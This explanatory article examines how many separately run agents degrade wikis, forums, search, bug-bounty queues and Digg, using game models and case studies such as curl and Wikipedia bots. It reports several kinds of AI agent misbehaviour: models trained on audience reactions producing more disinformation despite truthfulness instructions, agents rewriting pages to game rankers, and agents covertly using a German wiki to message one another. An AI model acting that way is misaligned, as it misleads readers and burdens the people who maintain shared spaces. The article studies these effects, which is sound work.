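# How Many Separate AI Agents Can Degrade Shared Information Spaces

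## How can separate agents spoil a space they all use?

An information environment is a shared space, such as a wiki, a forum or a search index, where many parties publish and others look things up. Some of the publishing is done by agents, which are programs that post or edit pages by themselves. The person or organisation that runs an agent is its operator. A bot is an agent that follows its programmer's fixed rules, while an AI agent runs on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. When many operators run agents in one space, each for its own ends, the space can get worse for all of them and for its readers, even if every agent works as intended and nobody means harm.

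No one owns the whole of a shared information space. A company may own a search engine's servers, but the value lies in pages that other people wrote. Wikipedia depends on volunteers who pool their time and knowledge in a resource that, according to *Mining the commons* (Khattar and Kostakis, 2026), no single actor was supposed to be able to capture. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (Williams, 2026) likewise describes the scientific literature as an "information commons". The word "commons" comes from pasture that villagers grazed together. In the "tragedy of the commons", each herder adds animals because the herder keeps the whole gain, while everyone shares the harm from overgrazing.

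Unlike grass in a shared pasture, a text is not used up when someone reads it. Overuse of a shared information space instead uses up readers' attention, their trust in what they find, and the time of the people who maintain the space. *Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem* (Malhotra, 2026) argues that this happens to trust because it is hard to exclude anyone from a shared information environment, and heavy use of poor material lowers the credibility of everything else in it.

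Agents act on shared spaces by posting, editing and competing for rank, and each activity draws on a different scarce resource. Posting adds an item and uses up readers' attention. It continues as long as one more item earns its poster more than it costs, regardless of how many items readers want. Editing changes a page that can hold only one version at a time, so two operators with different aims can keep undoing each other's work. Publishers compete for rank by altering their own pages so that the ranker, the system that orders the results, places them higher. There are few top places, so when one publisher moves up, another moves down.

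### A game with four sellers

Suppose four sellers list similar lamps on a shared marketplace, and each writes either an honest listing or an exaggerated one. If all four are honest, each earns 10 a week. An exaggerated listing brings its seller 3 in extra sales. It also disappoints buyers, and some stop using the marketplace, which costs every seller 2, including the one who exaggerated. With *k* sellers exaggerating, an honest seller earns 10 − 2*k* and an exaggerating seller earns 13 − 2*k*.

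| How many of the other three exaggerate | Earnings if honest | Earnings if exaggerating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 |
| 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |

In every row, a seller gets 1 more by exaggerating, so all four do it, and each ends up with 5 instead of 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, yet all do worse when all defect. The result is an equilibrium, a state in which no party gains by changing only its own behaviour. A seller who becomes honest while the others keep exaggerating drops from 5 to 4. All four would be better off if they were all honest, but that is not an equilibrium, because any one of them could then go from 10 to 11 by exaggerating.

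The trouble comes from an externality, which is harm that one party's action does to others and that the party does not bear. Each exaggeration does 8 of damage and gains the seller 3, but the seller bears only 2 of the 8. More generally, let *b* be the private gain and *D* the total damage, spread evenly over *n* sellers. A seller gains by exaggerating when *b* > *D*/*n*, and exaggerating makes the group poorer when *b* < *D*. The dilemma exists whenever *b* lies between *D*/*n* and *D*, a range that widens as *n* grows. It arises because the sellers are separate, and their characters hardly matter. A firm that owned all four listings would bear the full 8 and stay honest. Even a firm that owned two would lose 4 to gain 3, and would hold back.

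The table leaves out buyers, who also lose. In markets where buyers have nowhere else to go and sellers keep their gains, buyers may be the only ones who lose. That case is no longer a prisoner's dilemma among sellers, though the externality remains. The example also assumes a single round with no memory and no rules. The outcome could be better if sellers met repeatedly or the marketplace punished false listings.

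People also check claims too little, because someone who verifies a claim helps every later reader but gets nothing from them in return. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (2025) models a market in which producers of poor content ignore its social cost and consumers under-invest in verification.

Trust also takes time to fall and to recover. Malhotra models it as a stock *T* between 0 and 1:

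d*T*/d*t* = *α* *g* (1 − *T*) − *β* *m* *T*

Here *g* and *m* are the average attention that readers give to credible and to low-credibility material, *α* is the strength of repair and *β* the strength of harm. Trust settles at *T* = *αg*/(*αg* + *βm*). If attention stayed evenly divided, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1 would leave trust at two-thirds, while *α* = 1 and *β* = 4 would leave it at one-fifth. In the full simulation, falling trust makes credible material harder to process, so readers drift towards low-credibility material and trust falls further. Each reader's choice is a tiny part of the average, so readers have the same problem as the sellers. Malhotra picked the parameter values that produce each regime, so the model shows that collapse can follow from ordinary private choices. It does not estimate how close any real site is to collapse.

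### When the measure becomes the target

Agents usually pursue clicks, votes or rank rather than what readers need, which is hard to measure. These proxies track usefulness reasonably well until someone starts working on them directly. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975, holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

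*Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) considers a website that rewrites its description of itself and so takes a share *α* of the attention in a search answer from a rival. The website gains *α* in exposure, and the reader's result changes by *α*(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻), where *r*⁺ is the relevance of the website's material and *r*⁻ is the relevance of the material it displaced. The website's objective includes only its exposure, so it gains even when it replaces a better source with a worse one.

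They then simulated a market of 100 websites, ten of which had AI agents that kept rewriting their descriptions to win more exposure. Over 60 active days of replayed search requests, the ten gained 48.6% more exposure than they had with fixed descriptions. The quality of the sites that the searching agent chose fell from 51.9 to 50.7 on a 100-point scale, a small loss, though only a tenth of the sites were adapting. By the last 20 days the descriptions had almost stopped changing, as they would near an equilibrium. A shorter comparison of five rewriting strategies is more telling, because the only strategy that materially raised exposure was also the only one that hurt users.

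In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how pursuing a proxy changes the models themselves. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the reactions of simulated customers, voters and social media users. One training method kept the messages that audiences preferred; the other also taught the model to predict what the audience thought of them. Harmful content rose in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The most quoted figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation for Qwen on social media, is an increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. The exception was Llama, whose disinformation on the same task fell from 7.78% to 5.53% with the second method. Competition for an audience therefore often increases falsehood, at least in simulation, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model and the task.

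### Harm without a culprit

Three other kinds of damage look similar to a reader. A single actor may flood a site with posts, a group may run a coordinated influence campaign through many accounts, or agents may cooperate with one another at the expense of the site that hosts them. In each of these cases, somebody is responsible whom a moderator can in principle find and block. The sellers' game has no such person, because if one exaggerating seller is banned, the other three still have reason to exaggerate.

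*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long survey from the Cooperative AI Foundation, is the standard reference for these distinctions. It sorts failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but still get in each other's way. Conflict, defined broadly, is any outcome among parties with partly different goals in which one could be made better off without making another worse off, such as overuse of a commons. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, such as price-fixing. The survey also lists seven risk factors that can contribute to any of these failures, including selection pressures, feedback loops and private information. Flooding by one agent is outside the survey's scope because it doesn't require a second agent.

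Most of what follows concerns conflict in this broad sense. This matters because Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating, whereas conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable. They also stress that alignment, in the narrow sense of an agent doing what its operator wants, does not solve the problem. Four perfectly obedient agents would still write four exaggerated listings. In one benchmark they cite, language models had to manage a shared fishery, a pasture and a pollution limit, and even the best models of 2024 kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of runs.

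A more recent experiment, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), isolates the effect of separateness by comparing one agent serving all users with a team in which each user had their own agent. In a task where researchers shared a computing budget, the single agent reached 64% of the best achievable value with Claude Opus 5. The team reached 30%, and 7% if its members could not message each other. The tasks involved budgets and calendars, not wikis. Greed explains only part of the result. As teams running Claude Sonnet 5 grew from four to sixteen agents, the share that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%, which is closer to miscoordination. In a clinic-booking task, however, clearer instructions lifted the Opus 5 team above the single agent.

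Wikis, forums and the open web lack even the common rules of such an experiment. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, calls these settings open environments, where no central authority governs the agents and an operator may not know who runs the agent it is dealing with, or even whether it is dealing with an agent.

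Real cases often fit more than one category. Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that in 2026 agents from a single company, OpenAI, turned a little-used German wiki into a message board for one another. In this case one operator flooded a site, and a group of agents also cooperated in a way that harmed the host. Researchers found traces of the same agents on more than 20 other websites, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Agenten* (2026) reports Reuters' judgement that some of the behaviour was "closer to spam".

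### What "degraded" means

The word covers at least five different things, and they do not always move together.

Relevance is whether people find what they were looking for. A common measure is nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). Judges grade each result, for instance from 0 to 3. The score is the sum of these grades, with less weight given to results further down the list, divided by the same sum for the best possible ordering. A perfect list scores 1, or 100 on the scale Guo and colleagues use.

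Accuracy can be tested by checking claims against a source. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles, then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the articles repeatedly in different styles and answer the questions after each rewrite. The number of correct answers fell gradually across versions, even though no one was trying to deceive. Both models are old now, so we can infer little about current systems from the rate of loss.

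Diversity concerns how many distinct sources and viewpoints a reader can reach. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns of "monocultures" that favour certain ways of gathering information and weighing evidence. Researchers can measure diversity by the similarity between texts or by the share of exposure that goes to the largest sites. In Guo and colleagues' simulated market, the top ten sites' share fell after the rewriting began, so diversity improved by the second measure, but relevance got worse.

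Stability is how long a page or ranking lasts before someone changes it. On a wiki, the usual measure is the number of reverts, which are edits that restore an earlier version. High stability can be misleading, since the same simulated market became very stable at a worse level.

The last effect is extra work to check and maintain the space, which is visible in backlogs, deletions and the hours volunteers spend on repairs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes AI content in volumes too large for people to verify, although no single deployment does the damage. This work can grow for a long time without readers noticing, because volunteers are doing it.

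### What AI agents change

Spam, edit conflicts and ranking tricks are older than language models, but AI agents make it cheaper to take part in shared spaces. Hammond and colleagues point out that software is easy to copy, so a developer can spread the cost of training one system over millions of running instances. In the model in *The Economics of Information Pollution*, cheaper AI increases the supply of low-quality content.

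Fluent text from AI agents is also harder to filter, since older filters could rely on stock phrases. Guo and colleagues tried a filter that deleted fixed promotional wording. It missed the descriptions that AI agents had rewritten, and it weakened the descriptions of sites that had changed nothing.

The largest difference between bots and AI agents is probably that agents adapt. A bot can react to its surroundings, but only in the ways its rules specify. Reid and colleagues define an AI agent by a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the outcome and tries again, perhaps with another strategy. An agent that can see its own click counts can therefore learn to exaggerate, if that gets clicks, without being told to. Each agent is also adapting to a space that the others keep changing. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) makes this point about optimising systems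 in general, and adds that changes that take an organisation months may take an AI system days.

Many agents run on the same few models, so they may adapt in similar ways. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave groups of 50 GPT agents a choice of roads and a routing tip. Adding one sentence, which warned that others might follow the tip, made the agents crowd one road and leave the alternative nearly empty. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44. Choosing a road is very different from writing a page, but the same mechanism could lead operators who have never been in contact to publish near-identical material at the same time. A moderator would have trouble telling this from a coordinated campaign.

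## Why does spam settle at a level nobody wants?

Spammers keep adding posts to a forum as long as a new post earns more than it costs, but each one takes readers away from the rest. Income per post falls until a new post earns only what it costs, and the volume of low-value posts stops growing. This is the spam equilibrium, and by the time a forum reaches it, useful posts may be very hard to find.

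To work out where the growth stops, suppose readers open *R* posts a day in total, and each read of a spam post is worth *v* to the spammer. There are *U* useful posts and *S* spam posts, and a spam post costs *c* to make. If readers are equally likely to open any post, each one gets *R*/(*U* + *S*) reads, and a spam post earns *vR*/(*U* + *S*). If anyone is free to start spamming, new posts keep coming while that figure is above *c*. They stop when

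*U* + *S* = *vR*/*c*

Suppose a forum has 500 useful posts and gets 1,000 reads a day, each worth $0.02 to a spammer, or $20 in total. If a post costs $0.01, the total settles at 20/0.01 = 2,000 posts, of which 1,500 are spam. The useful posts make up a quarter of the total, so they get 250 reads a day instead of 1,000. If software cuts the cost to $0.0001 a post, the total settles at 200,000, and the useful posts get 2.5 reads a day between them.

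The spammers gain nothing from this either. At $0.01 per post, their 1,500 posts cost $15 to make and get 750 reads, which are worth $15. At $0.0001 per post, they spend $19.95 and take in $19.95. With the cheaper software, they compete against more than a hundred times as many posts and still make no profit.

A single company that controlled all the spam would post far less. Its profit is *vRS*/(*U* + *S*) − *cS*, which is highest when the total number of posts is √(*vRU*/*c*). At $0.01 a post, the forum would hold 1,000 posts, 500 of them spam. The company would make $5 a day, and the useful posts would get 500 reads. Like a single owner of all four lamp listings, the company loses when its extra posts take reads from its earlier ones. When the forum holds 2,000 posts, three-quarters of the reads that a new spam post attracts would otherwise have gone to other spam.

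Attracting more readers would not help the useful posts, because at equilibrium each post gets *c*/*v* reads whatever the size of the audience. If the forum doubled its audience to 2,000 reads a day, spammers would double the total to 4,000 posts, and the useful ones would still get 250 reads in total. The total number of posts doesn't depend on the number of useful ones either. If half the useful authors stopped posting, 250 more spam posts would replace theirs.

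### What a filter changes

Suppose the forum installs a filter that stops 99% of spam and never blocks a useful post. A spammer now has to make 100 posts to get one through, so each visible spam post costs 100 × $0.0001 = $0.01. The visible total goes back to 2,000, as if posting were still expensive. But spammers have to submit about 150,000 posts a day to keep 1,500 visible, and the forum has to process all of them.

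| | Cost per post | Spam submitted | Total posts visible | Reads of useful posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spam | – | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Costly posting | $0.01 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 250 |
| Cheap posting | $0.0001 | 199,500 | 200,000 | 2.5 |
| Cheap posting, 99% filter | $0.0001 | 150,000 | 2,000 | 250 |

If the filter stops a share *f* of spam, spammers submit *vR*/*c* − *U*/(1 − *f*) posts. A filter can therefore hide most spam from readers while barely reducing the number of posts the servers must process. One that stops 90% lowers submissions only from 199,500 to 195,000. At 99.5% they fall to 100,000, and at 99.75% spamming stops paying. If spammers learn to reword their posts and the catch rate drops even slightly, from 99% to 98%, the total number of visible posts doubles and useful posts lose half their reads.

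Email had a similar problem long before AI agents. By 2012, spammers were sending about 100 billion messages a day, and email providers blocked most of them before they reached even the junk folder (Conversable Economist, *The Economics of Spam*, 2012). The providers still had to receive those messages, so their mail servers needed more than five times the capacity they would have needed without spam (Hern, *The economics of spam*, 2012).

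Spam survived on tiny returns because sending it was so cheap. *Spamalytics*, a 2008 paper by Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, measured how often spam emails lead to sales, which until then had been mostly guesswork. It found about one sale for every 12.5 million emails, according to a short post by Buytaert with the same title. At $100 a sale, a million emails would earn $8, so a spammer would profit only if sending them cost less than that. The big networks kept costs down by sending from thousands of hijacked computers, whose owners paid for the machines and the electricity.

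*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is roughly $100 of harm for each dollar of revenue, and the true ratio is probably higher because the harm estimate covers only the United States.

### Where the assumptions fail

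Entry into email spam is only partly free. Conversable Economist recounts that global email traffic fell by a third when one large spammer went offline in 2009. Nobody in the forum example is big enough to have that effect. With free entry, rivals should eventually replace a spammer that leaves, but building a network of hijacked machines takes time and skill. An AI agent that can open accounts and write posts probably brings real spam closer to free entry.

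People stop reading a channel that wastes their time, so the number of reads isn't fixed. *Information congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2009) presents a model in which people give messages attention according to the average benefit they expect, while the marginal sender, whose message is barely profitable, determines how crowded the channel gets. Raising the cost of sending can improve the average message, so people examine more messages. But higher costs aren't always better. Depending on conditions, senders in the model may send too many messages, too few, or the wrong ones.

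In the forum example, spam would fall if disillusioned readers read less, but the useful posts wouldn't benefit. If reads fell from 1,000 to 500, the number of posts at $0.01 each would halve to 1,000. The useful posts would still get 250 reads, which would be half of the total instead of a quarter.

The least realistic assumption is that every post has an equal chance of being read. Most sites rank posts using votes, follower counts or an algorithm. If the ranking reflects usefulness, a site can hold an enormous amount of spam that hardly anyone sees, but ranking also gives spammers a reason to fake votes. Spammers may also want links for their effect on search rankings. Those links can be profitable even if no person reads them, so crowding no longer limits their volume. On Moltbook, a forum built for AI agents, the readers are also software, so the supply of reads may grow with the number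 of posts.

### When a person has to check every submission

A post on a crowded forum can go unread, but a report of a security flaw in widely used software can't safely be ignored. The people who receive such reports try to check all of them, so each report's chance of being checked does not fall much when others send more. Reports therefore lack the limit that stops growth in the forum example, where each extra post makes the others less likely to be read.

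Suppose a report has a probability *p* of earning a reward *b*, and that it costs the sender *m* to write and someone else *k* to check. The sender profits on average if *pb* > *m*, and has no reason to consider *k*. But the report is worth having only if *pV* > *m* + *k*, where *V* is the value of a genuine find.

Say the reward is $1,000. If writing a report takes a day's work worth $200, it pays only for people who think they have at least a one in five chance of getting the reward. If an AI system writes it for $1, a one in a thousand chance is enough. The effort of writing used to keep weak reports out before anyone had to read them, but cheap AI writing leaves the receivers to screen them. *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication* (Van Zandt, 2004) describes the general principle that a higher cost of sending shifts the task of screening messages from receivers to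 senders, who know what the messages contain.

The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that has perhaps 30 billion installations. In April 2019 it started a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting security flaws, on a platform called HackerOne. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, has published detailed results in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) and earlier posts. In its first five and a half years the scheme received 477 reports and paid out $84,260, an average of about $177 per report, counting the useless ones, and $1,220 per rewarded flaw. At that rate, someone whose reports each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a reward would still have averaged $1.22 per report.

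Most of those early reports were already worthless. About 15% identified a security flaw, 19% an ordinary bug, and 65% neither. This did little harm, because a bad report usually took only a few minutes to recognise and dismiss. Long, plausible reports did more harm, as Stenberg observed at the time: "The better crap we get, the worse the problem gets."

AI made reports of that kind easy to produce. By July 2025, three or four members of the seven-person security team typically spent half an hour to three hours each on a report, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl. In 2025, the share of reports that identified real flaws fell below 5%. At that rate, the team had to check at least 20 reports on average to find one flaw, which could take 30 to 240 hours. In one December week, it received twelve submissions through HackerOne and confirmed none,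 according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of 20 December 2025.

HackerOne lowers the reputation of people who send bad reports, but a newcomer can open another account. Stenberg considered charging an entry fee but decided against it, partly because it would keep out some people with real findings. On 26 January 2026 he announced that the bounty, which had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, would end on the 31st.

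The simple model fits rather well up to this point, but it does not fit what happened at other projects. HackerOne gave Stenberg figures for comparable open-source programmes that also paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Their report volumes stayed flat or fell slightly over the same year, even though reporters could use the same AI tools there. AI tools that make reports easy to write and a cash reward are therefore not enough to flood a queue, and Stenberg could not say why curl suffered more.

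### Better reports and a longer queue

Reports declined after the bounty ended, but Stenberg thought it was too early to draw conclusions, and some AI-written junk was still arriving (*Daniel's week*, 12 February 2026). The drop may also have come from curl's switch to GitHub's reporting system. The switch turned out to be a mistake, and curl went back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without a bounty (Stenberg, *curl security moves again*, 2026).

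Later events went against the model. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) that junk reports were no longer a problem. The share of reports that identified confirmed flaws was back at 15–16%, and many more of the rest identified ordinary bugs. Yet reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and almost all were written with AI.

Reports continued after the reward ended, which suggests that money wasn't the only motive. Some people report flaws for credit or to help, and in 2025 Stenberg had already noticed that many senders of bad reports sincerely believed they were being useful. The quality of reports probably improved because AI tools, which had earlier made false reports easy to write, became good enough to make real flaws easy to find. Ending the bounty may also have helped, but the two changes came within weeks of each other, so their effects can't be separated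 using curl's figures.

The better reports were harder on the team than the junk. On one Thursday in May, 18 arrived within 24 hours, the same number that had arrived over two months two years earlier, according to *Daniel's week* of 18 May 2026 (Stenberg). By the end of the month, reports averaged more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. For each one, somebody had to verify the claim, judge its severity, write a fix, find out when the flaw had entered the code and draft a public notice. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg described spending almost all day on this work and worrying about his colleagues.

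In July 2026 curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole month. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how the developers rested and returned to work they had put off. Stenberg could not yet tell whether attackers had benefited. The team expected a month's backlog to arrive at once when reports reopened in August, but it got seven in the first week, one of them a confirmed flaw (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 8 August 2026). Perhaps some reporters had gone to other projects, where Stenberg saw no such lull. By October he was again describing an avalanche.

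Turning away AI-written reports would have been a serious mistake. On 14 October curl released a version that fixed 22 vulnerabilities, as Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). One was rated "high", the project's second-highest severity level, and was only the third to get that rating since 2021. In rare conditions, it let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. A researcher at the AI company Anthropic found it with the company's new scanning service for open-source software.

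On 5 November the same service sent curl 45 more claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team judged five to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs, and three not to be bugs. The remaining report was dangerously wrong, because its suggested change would have created the flaw it described. So 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, compared with about 35% in the bounty's first years. But nobody had run into most of these problems in practice, and eleven of the bugs remained unfixed when he wrote. He was prepared to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

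AI tools have made curl safer. By November 2026, Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities that year, almost as many as the bounty had produced in nearly seven years. Earlier, the developers had run AI tools on the code themselves, which led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, according to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*.

This is congestion without spam, as if the useful posts in the forum example now exceeded what readers can handle on their own. Each report may be worth having, but its sender does none of the work of checking it, and reports of minor flaws delay the search for serious ones. The team can't discard these reports, because if curl refuses to register a genuine flaw in the public vulnerability catalogue, someone can appeal and another body will register it instead.

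Since 26 October 2026, curl has required people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, and has kept only more serious ones private. More than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below "high" severity. The project wants outsiders to help check the reports. Public reporting also lets attackers see the flaws a little earlier, but the project accepts that risk for minor ones.

### Queues at other open-source projects

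Many projects have seen the same rise in AI-assisted security reports. When Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon in April, people from more than two dozen projects confirmed it, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python, Django and git. He called the poll unscientific, and people whose projects were receiving many such reports were more likely to answer. Several projects also followed curl in taking a summer break, though Stenberg does not name them or say how much of their report intake they closed.

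Outside contributors also send curl pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. In January, while the security team was giving up on the bounty, Stenberg reported no such trouble with pull requests, although other projects had it. About 200 automated jobs test each change to curl, and no person needs to look at a change until it passes. Writing a pull request with AI takes as little effort as writing a security report, but checking it also takes little effort, at least in the first round. A report that claims a subtle flaw in how curl handles memory has no equivalent test, so it goes straight to a person.

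The comparison isn't perfect, because curl never paid for pull requests. It still suggests that the gap between the effort of making a submission and the effort of checking it matters more than the number of submissions. That gap may also narrow because checking gets easier. By autumn, AI-written reports often included a working demonstration of the flaw, which makes a claim much easier to test and used to be among the hardest parts of a reporter's job. But the reports' length makes them harder to check. Stenberg complains that every report now runs to hundreds of lines and repeats itself.

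### Digg and the problem of fake votes

Checking is harder still when the submission is a vote. Digg, founded in 2004 and once one of the most popular sites on the web, let users share links and vote on them, and the votes decided what others saw. Its founder, Kevin Rose, bought it back in 2025 with the Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian, and a new version opened to the public on 14 January 2026 (TechSpot, 2026). It closed two months later, and on 13 March its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, blamed the closure on "an unprecedented bot problem" (9to5Mac, *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return*).

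In its statement *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next*, Digg said that AI agents and automated accounts arrived within hours of the launch. It banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors' products, but these measures failed. The company had expected bots but underestimated their number, speed and sophistication.

Votes lift useful posts above the spam only if they come from voters who actually liked the posts. A moderator can test the claims in a suspicious security report, but a vote contains almost nothing to check, so the moderator has to investigate the account behind it. Banning that account does little if the spammer can easily replace it, as an AI agent may be able to. Once readers suspect the votes, they have no reason to trust the order of the posts, and the site becomes much like the forum in the example, where a useful post has no better chance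 than any other.

Digg admitted that, besides its trouble with bots, it had underestimated how strongly existing platforms hold on to their users. Reuters reported that the company had failed to find a market against established rivals. A site with few real users is easier for bots to dominate, so the two problems may have made each other worse. Digg cut its staff to a small core team and planned another attempt.

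## Did Wikipedia's bots fight one another?

Wikipedia is a good place to look for agents that repeatedly undo each other's work, because it has had bots since 2002 and keeps a public history of its edits. Two research teams searched that history for fights between bots and reached almost opposite conclusions.

### What the bots do and how they get in

Wikipedia's bots do repetitive work for the volunteers who run them. The first, Rambot, wrote articles on American counties and cities from census data. In *The Roles Bots Play in Wikipedia*, Zheng, Albano and colleagues (2019) counted 1,601 registered bots on the English edition, where bots made about 10% of edits. Twenty-four had each made over a million edits. Some bots fix links or spelling, and others tag articles that lack sources. Before 2013, many also maintained the links between articles on the same subject in different languages.

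The English Wikipedia's bot policy requires operators to get approval from the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of experienced volunteers, before their bots may edit articles. The operator describes the task and shows that it is harmless, useful and supported by the community, and other editors can comment. The group then usually allows a short trial, in which the operator checks the bot's edits and fixes its mistakes. Approval covers only the task described, so a completely new task usually needs a new request.

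Wikipedia's bot policy requires each bot to edit from its own account, which must be recognisable as a bot's and name the operator. The operator must answer complaints and repair any damage, and any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its approved task. The policy bars unsupervised bots from most changes that depend on context, such as converting one regional spelling of English to another. Otherwise, two bots converting spellings in opposite directions could undo each other's edits indefinitely.

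### The evidence for fighting

In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) studied 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010, roughly its first ten years. They identified 1,549 bots from account names and an official list, then checked the accounts' user pages.

The researchers found reverts by computing a hash of every version of every article. A hash is a short code that is the same for identical texts, so when a later version had the same hash as an earlier one, someone had restored the earlier text. The researchers recorded this as a revert of whoever had made the first change after the earlier version. They excluded cases where editors undid their own work and reverts between a bot and its owner.

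On the English edition, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the period, while the average person reverted other people 3 times. However, bots make far more edits than people, and per edit they reverted each other less often than people did.

| Edition | Bot-bot reverts per bot | Bot-bot reverts per 1,000 edits | Human-human reverts per person | Human-human reverts per 1,000 edits |
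|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 105 | 2 | 3.1 | 79 |
| German | 24 | 4 | 2.2 | 69 |
| Portuguese | 185 | 6 | 2.3 | 66 |
| Arabic | 162 | 11 | 2.2 | 44 |

Per edit, people on the English edition reverted one another about forty times as often as bots did. The gap in reverts between German and Portuguese bots shrinks from nearly eight to one when counted per bot to about three to two when counted per edit. Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledged that the higher count per bot did not mean bots fought more than people.

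Their case for conflict rested more on how the reverts unfolded. For each pair of editors *i* and *j*, they kept a running score that rose by 1 when *i* reverted *j* and fell by 1 when *j* reverted *i*. If *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ are the total reverts in each direction, then

imbalance = |*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ| / (*r*ᵢ + *r*ⱼ)

reciprocity = turning points / (*r*ᵢ + *r*ⱼ − 1)

A turning point occurs when one editor makes a revert and the other makes the next. If two editors alternate over four reverts, the imbalance is 0 and the reciprocity is 1. If one editor makes all four, the imbalance is 1 and the reciprocity is 0.

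By these measures, bots retaliated more than people. On the English edition, 46% of bot pairs had at least one reciprocated revert, compared with 9% of human pairs. Successive reverts between two bots typically came about a month apart, and some exchanges continued for years. The number of bot-bot reverts kept rising, and the share of pairs with a reciprocated revert did not fall. The researchers concluded that well-meant bots "may end up in continuous disagreement", probably because their owners had no formal way to coordinate. When it publicised the study, the University of Oxford added that people were not spotting the problems early enough.

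The paper was more cautious than that summary. Most of the disagreement came from bots that maintained links between Wikipedia's language editions. In 2013 many editions began to take those links from Wikidata, a shared database, and the researchers believed the conflict had then ended.

### What the reverts were for

In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) examined whether these reverts were really conflicts. Both had contributed to Wikipedia for over ten years, and Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts it. They knew how to interpret the edit histories, but they may also have been more inclined than outsiders to view the site favorably. They published their code and data.

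The later team needed details missing from the earlier team's published data, so they went back to Wikipedia's edit history. They covered seven of the 13 editions, extended the period to the end of 2016, and found 561,936 reverts between bots in articles.

Few of these reverts looked like fights. The median revert came 62 days after the edit it undid, and on the English edition the median was 138 days. In 93.9% of cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on the same page.

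That figure can be consistent with the 46% of English bot pairs that had a reciprocated revert, because the two measure different things. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair across all pages, while Geiger and Halfaker looked at each page separately. Suppose two bots repair links on thousands of pages. The first undoes the second's edit to an article on Lima in March, and the second undoes the first's edit to an article on Oslo in April. Tsvetkova and colleagues would count this as a reciprocated exchange with a month between reverts, whereas Geiger and Halfaker would count two unrelated reverts and no retaliation.

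Geiger and Halfaker then read individual cases, including one in which press coverage had presented Xqbot and DarknessBot as fighting. Both bots had edited a redirect, a page that sends readers from an alternative title to the main article, which here covered relations between Japan and the United States. In February 2009 an editor renamed the main article by adding spaces around the dash. The redirect still pointed to the old title, which now redirected to the new one, so readers had to go through two redirects. Xqbot fixed this within five hours by pointing the first redirect straight to the new title. Later that year another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot pointed the redirect back to the original title.

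DarknessBot's edit counted as a revert of Xqbot's under the usual definition, although both bots were running the same code for this task and correctly following a change that people had made. Renaming an article in one language edition caused similar reverts, because bots had to update the links to it in the other editions. Bots also produced reverts when one added a notice that a page was locked and another removed it after the lock expired.

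To classify the rest, they used the short summaries that bots leave with their edits. They wrote more than 60 text patterns to match different kinds of work, and checked random samples of each kind against the actual changes. Redirects and language links accounted for 95.8% of the reverts in articles. After they removed all known routine maintenance, 3.5% remained, made up of identified fights, edits with "revert" in the summary, and edits they could not classify. They therefore estimated, at their most cautious, that no more than 4% of bot-bot reverts in articles were real conflicts.

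They then narrowed this to cases where the same two bots had reverted each other more than once on a page, counting only reverts made within 180 days of the edit they undid.

| Bot-bot reverts in articles | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 561,936 | 100% |
| Repeated on the same page, each within 180 days | 30,642 | 5.5% |
| The same, without known upkeep | 3,007 | 0.5% |
| The same, matched to an identified fight | 1,732 | 0.3% |

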